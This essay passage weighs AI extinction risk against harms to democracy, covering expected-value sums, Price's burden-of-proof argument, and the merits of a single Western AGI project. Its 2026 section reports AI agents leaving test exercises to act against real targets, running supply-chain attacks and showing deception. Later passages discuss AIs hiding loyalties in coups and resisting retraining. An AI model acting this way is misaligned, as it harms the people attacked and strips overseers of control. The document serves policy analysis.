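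Giella reports that in the 2026 midterm elections, two months after Coxon's warning, American voters passed 46 of 47 measures to restrict data centres. Many were probably thinking about electricity bills or noise, so the result doesn't show that fear of extinction moved them to act, but it is hard to call them paralysed. They also had something definite to vote on. Sanders could likewise tell frightened voters to ask their senators to support a bill, whereas Coxon mainly asked other researchers to speak up.

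## What is the case for putting extinction first?

Someone can care a great deal about democracy and friendship and still think that preventing extinction should come first, because both need living people. Voters can remove a bad government and a lonely person can make friends, but after extinction nobody would be left to repair anything. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who thought that machines replacing humans as the most intelligent beings on Earth were "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", though he added that people urgently needed to confront bias too.

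This shows that extinction would be worse than almost anything else, but it doesn't settle what to work on. A hospital treats a heart attack before a broken wrist, but it doesn't ignore the wrist because the patient might have a heart attack one day. Defenders of the extinction framing therefore have to address how likely extinction is and whether anyone can prevent it.

### Multiplying deaths by probability

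Suppose AI has a 1% chance, a number invented for illustration, of killing all eight billion people and a 99% chance of killing no one. The expected, or average, death toll is then 80 million. About that many people would die in road crashes worldwide over 67 years at the present rate of roughly 1.2 million a year.

| Invented chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected deaths avoided by cutting the risk by a tenth |
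|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 80 million |
| 1% | 80 million | 8 million |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 80,000 |
| One in a billion | 8 | Fewer than 1 |

The result depends on the first column, which nobody has measured. But a minister can't ignore a high estimate just because she thinks it is probably wrong. Suppose she is 95% sure that the sceptics are right and the risk is zero, but thinks there is a 5% chance that Evan Hubinger is right and the risk is 10%. Her own estimate should then be 0.5%, or 40 million expected deaths.

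The calculation also leaves out harms other than death. A dictator who took over the world without killing anyone would score zero, and so would a generation of people who forgot how to comfort one another. The minister could add points for lost freedom, but she would have to decide how many years of freedom are worth one life, and a colleague who chose a different number might get the opposite ranking. Counting the people who would never be born, as Jonathan Schell did, would make extinction look far worse.

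She also needs to know what her money would achieve. Suppose that $1 billion spent on mosquito nets would save 200,000 lives. To do as well, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9975%. Nobody could tell whether such a small reduction had happened. The money might even raise the risk, for example if research that made AI easier to control also made it easier to sell, and so sped up the race between companies.

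The calculation also ignores what people gain by taking the risk. Growiec and Prettner included those gains by imagining a planner who wants to make people as well off as possible over time. Even if AI raised economic growth to 30% a year, this planner would allow it only if the one-off risk of extinction were below 0.28%. Hubinger's 10% is more than 35 times higher. The limit is low because extra wealth matters less to people who are already rich, while everyone would lose everything in an extinction.

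If nobody could stop AI development, the planner would give up at least 10% of the world's consumption every year to avoid the danger, even using the low risk estimates of a sceptic like Yann LeCun. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. However, the 10% figure is for removing the risk completely, which nobody is offering to do.

People had done similar sums for particle colliders, which some feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article on attempts to stop such experiments, multiplied the human population by $5 million, a standard value for one life. With six billion people, the loss comes to $30 quadrillion, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster would count as a cost of $30 million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), about a collider on Long Island,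 considered the objection that such sums leave out the benefits of the research. It accepted that benefits matter, but pointed out that they cannot make a risk negligible. Similarly, a company that hopes to cure cancer with AI may have a good reason to take a risk, but it still owes the public an honest account of how large the risk is.

### Big bang, low bar

Some defenders make a more modest argument that doesn't need a precise probability. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He offers the title as a slogan for this principle.

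Price borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room examines many people whose chest pain turns out to be harmless, because missing one heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. A criminal court lets some guilty people go because it considers convicting an innocent person the worse mistake. In both cases, the burden of proof depends on which error would do more damage. Price concludes that people who want to set extinction aside carry the heavier burden, because the human species might die out if they are wrong.

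His main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied its booster rockets, had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. They argued for hours against launching. A NASA manager asked whether they expected him to wait until April, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. NASA's leaders had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted estimated the risk at about one in 100.

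Price suggests that AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which he estimates has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He calls this a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk, since a plane crash doesn't kill everybody.

One objection is that nobody has a reliable probability for extinction by AI. Price replies that Boisjoly had no large trials to rely on either. People who decide about risks usually have to use experts' rough judgements, and waiting for better ones is also a decision.

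Another objection is known as Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you with an astronomical number of happy days. He is almost certainly lying, but if you multiply a tiny probability by a large enough reward, you should apparently hand over the wallet. By the same reasoning, anyone could stop any project by inventing a terrible enough disaster. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general but says it doesn't apply to AI, because experts' estimates of the danger are far from tiny. That reply depends on how reliable the estimates are, and some people who say "10%" mean that they have very little idea.

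Still, people can examine a danger on little evidence and dismiss it afterwards. Physicists examined the fears about colliders, noted that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth and the Moon at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them, and went ahead. Nobody has found comparable reassurance about superintelligence, which has no natural equivalent.

Price's principle is a good answer to *Nature*, whose editors had told people to stop talking about doomsday, but a much weaker answer to Price's more moderate opponents. Richards and colleagues, for example, already support some research on extinction and object only to making it a global priority. They could accept the whole principle, because it covers when to look at a danger but not which danger should come first.

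### What changed in 2026

Sceptics have often relied on lists of things AI can't do. Häggström describes how Konstantine Arkoudas used a long list of GPT-4's reasoning errors to deny that it was intelligent, even though people make such errors too. Such lists go out of date quickly. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, recalls that there were plausible reasons to expect a slowdown in each of the past three years, but that almost every measure of AI progress kept rising.

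The evidence about AI's behaviour has also become more worrying. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had run one hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent left the exercise and took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

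AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported on 28 September that, in a similar test, OpenAI's latest model attacked targets outside the exercise more often than two earlier models had. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the target relies on.) This time the whole internet was simulated, and the researchers had turned off the filters meant to block such attacks. On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reported that the company had found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without asking for further instructions.

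AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, reports the third finding, that both models broke into a simulated company network on their own, although its designers had not planted any way in. The test was the institute's hardest of its kind so far. The researchers had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what the public versions would do.

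These results are hard to reconcile with the view that AI can only answer questions, or that it does no more than people ask. They have less bearing on Richards and colleagues' point that a hostile machine would first need a fully automated economy, because breaking into a company's network doesn't show that a machine could run a copper mine. OpenAI's decision also shows that a company can catch a badly behaved model before releasing it to customers, though its own staff may already be using it.

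Some experts have changed their minds. Paul Christiano had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people could make it safe. Semafor reported that in September he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". We learn more from his alarm than from another warning by a lifelong pessimist, although both are forecasts.

Watney compares preparing for rapid progress to buying a fire extinguisher, which people do without expecting their house to burn down. That is a good argument for cheap precautions, such as testing models and training inspectors. Stopping AI development would be more like moving out of the house, so it needs more evidence that a fire is likely.

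### Is democracy the distraction?

The critics' charge can also be reversed, because talk of AI's harm to democracy and empathy can hide the risk of extinction. If AI sounds like one more threat to elections or friendships, people will reach for familiar remedies, such as labels on political adverts, limits on children's screen time, a lawsuit, or a change of government at the next election. But a company could obey all of those rules and still build a machine that killed everyone.

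In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Nate Soares urges his allies to talk about extinction directly. Some of them would rather talk about unemployment, terrorism or the water that data centres use, because they think the public will accept these concerns more easily. He gives four reasons against doing so. People are good at noticing when someone isn't giving their real reasons. Politicians don't need the subject softened for them. Measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism won't stop anyone from building superintelligence. And there may be too little time to start with familiar problems and lead the public from there to extinction.

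In support of the second reason, Soares describes dinners where people worried about AI cautiously raised the danger of terrorists, and an elected official replied that he was more afraid of AI that improves itself and kills everyone. Soares finds this encouraging, but politicians who accept a dinner invitation to discuss AI risk may be more worried about it than their colleagues.

California offers some support for the reverse charge, that worry about immediate harms draws attention away from extinction. Swoboda and colleagues thought Governor Newsom's deepfake laws and his veto of SB 1047 showed that extinction did not dominate his agenda, but someone like Soares could say that deepfakes did. We don't know what Newsom would have done if nobody had mentioned deepfakes, and he gave other reasons for the veto. Hoes and Gilardi's main conclusion doesn't help either, because it is about the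 opposite effect, whether extinction talk reduces worry about immediate harms.

Soares's best point is about honesty, and it is partly an argument about democracy. A campaigner who thinks AI will kill everybody but asks voters to restrict it because of water use is hiding her real reason from them. But by the same standard, critics who sincerely think AI's greatest danger is to democracy are being honest when they say so.

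Häggström planned his essay expecting to find both camps accusing each other of stealing attention, but he found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from people who work on AI's existing harms. He says his sympathies are with the other camp, so his impression may be biased. Soares does want people who really fear extinction to talk about that instead of milder worries, but he also says that job loss and bioterrorism are real problems.

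### How the worries can help one another

Economists call two goods substitutes if people buy less of one when they buy more of the other, like tea and coffee, and complements if people buy them together, like printers and ink. The distraction hypothesis and the reverse charge both treat worries about AI as substitutes.

Häggström points out that the distraction argument makes sense only if total attention to AI is fixed. If talk of extinction makes people take AI's effects on society more seriously, some of the new attention may go to the other problems. He cites a 2023 experiment by Friedrich in which people who had read about AI safety became more willing to support work on AI's existing harms. Arvind Narayanan, who had examined election deepfakes with Sayash Kapoor, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He thought the two camps had often benefited from each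 other's work, even though they generally refused to work together.

The remedies often overlap too. An inspector who checks whether a model deceives its makers could also check whether it manipulates its users. A law that slows the release of untested models would give schools and courts more time to prepare.

Some of the people most worried about extinction have also studied how AI could concentrate power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar came to the subject from research on AI takeover, and their report on AI-enabled coups describes a workforce of machines loyal only to a country's leaders. In *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post introducing the report, one of them called the danger "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". In both a coup and a takeover, an AI system can hide its loyalties and gradually gain access to weapons, money and government computers, though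 in a coup it does so in obedience to a person.

Rose Hadshar told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that slower changes could be just as dangerous as a coup. AI might make people less able to understand what is happening in the world, and growing inequality might leave a small elite in control of political and economic decisions. Her concern is close to what critics of extinction talk say about democracy, but she takes AI takeover seriously.

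The political case against AI companies doesn't depend on the odds of extinction. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why "ruthless private companies" should have so much power over the human future, whether or not AI kills everyone. If a company's leaders believe their own warnings, they are risking other people's lives without permission, and even if the warnings are wrong, they are still deciding how millions of people will work, learn and vote. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at zero can therefore want public control of AI at least as much as Hubinger does. But "public control" could mean either a regulator accountable to parliament or a laboratory accountable to a president.

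### Agreeing without agreeing why

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for a decision that people accept for different reasons, or without settling their reasons. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a famous example. Jacques Maritain, a French philosopher who took part in discussions about its foundations, reported that people with violently opposed beliefs could agree on the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

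AI policy is a promising place for such agreements, because governments have to act before anyone can settle how likely extinction is. A voter may want rules against AI disinformation to protect an election, while a researcher who fears extinction may want them so that the public can recognise a real emergency. Limits on surveillance could also appeal to both, because they protect privacy now and might stop a future ruler from permanently imposing one set of values on everyone.

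These agreements have drawbacks. People who can't agree on a rule may settle for a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which anyone can sign because it doesn't bind them to anything. A useful agreement would name the test, who carries it out, and what happens to a company that fails. An agreement may also lose support when circumstances change. If researchers found a reliable way to align AI, people who had supported audits only because of the risk of extinction might lose interest, but a mother who wanted the same auditors to check her daughter's companion chatbot would still need them. An early compromise can also end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy.

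### Where the aims conflict

No agreement of this kind can remove a genuine conflict between two aims. The clearest one is over central control. Ada and Ben's imaginary choice about a single state project has a real counterpart in proposals to merge the West's efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examined what would happen. (Forethought is the research organisation where Hadshar works.)

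A single Western project would have no Western rival to race against, so its managers might take more time over safety. The United States might also gain a bigger lead over China, and could use that lead to pause at the most dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects, speeding up, or trying harder to steal the American model, which would make the race worse.

The effect on concentrated power is easier to predict. Competing companies have to sell their best systems to keep up, while a single project could keep its best system for itself. Fewer outside experts would also be able to discover a secret loyalty in that system. A government could give the project independent overseers and let many firms sell access to its models, but it could later cancel those arrangements more easily than it could abolish competition between companies. Forethought's best guess was that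 merging the projects would do more harm than good, but its main conclusion was that nobody should be confident either way.

Spreading control of AI among many developers also has a drawback. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided warning about a single centralized project, grants that many separate developers would find it harder to agree on high safety standards. Even if most laboratories test their models carefully, one that doesn't may finish first.

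*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes a way to get some benefits of both. An international body would hold most of the world's advanced computing power in a few secure places, and no one could build a dangerous model elsewhere unnoticed. To stop that body from becoming a tyranny, member states could switch its computers off together or, in extreme cases, intervene alone. But a state that can shut down the world's most valuable computers has a powerful means of blackmail, and member states would have to agree on when to shut them down, though they can't agree on much smaller matters.

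How people should resolve such conflicts depends partly on how bad they think each outcome is. In the discussion under *AI-enabled coups*, one participant considered someone who thinks a human takeover would be a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. To use invented numbers, a measure against coups might lower the chance of a human takeover by five percentage points but raise the chance of an AI takeover by one. Anyone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should support it. But if a human takeover is a tenth as bad, the measure does more harm than good, because the five-point reduction is worth only half a point of AI takeover risk. The participant also noted that fear of coups might lead a government to demand more alignment audits, which would reduce both risks.

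An obedient AI that serves an autocrat is harder to deal with, because by one measure it is a success. Someone who uses AI to seize a country can't rely on people to keep the AI under control, since most people would oppose the plan. If the AI takes power and then hands it to him, his engineers have probably aligned it quite well. A researcher who counts only extinctions might record this as a good result, even though the country's citizens would have lost every means of changing their government.

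If an AI refused to help with a coup, it could stop the plotters from retraining it only by resisting. Alignment researchers fear that kind of resistance because nobody could then correct a system whose makers had given it the wrong goals. Instead of relying on the AI to resist, a country could require several independent institutions to approve any retraining of its most powerful systems. That would slow down urgent repairs, and a president who had already taken over the courts and the legislature might control all of those institutions.
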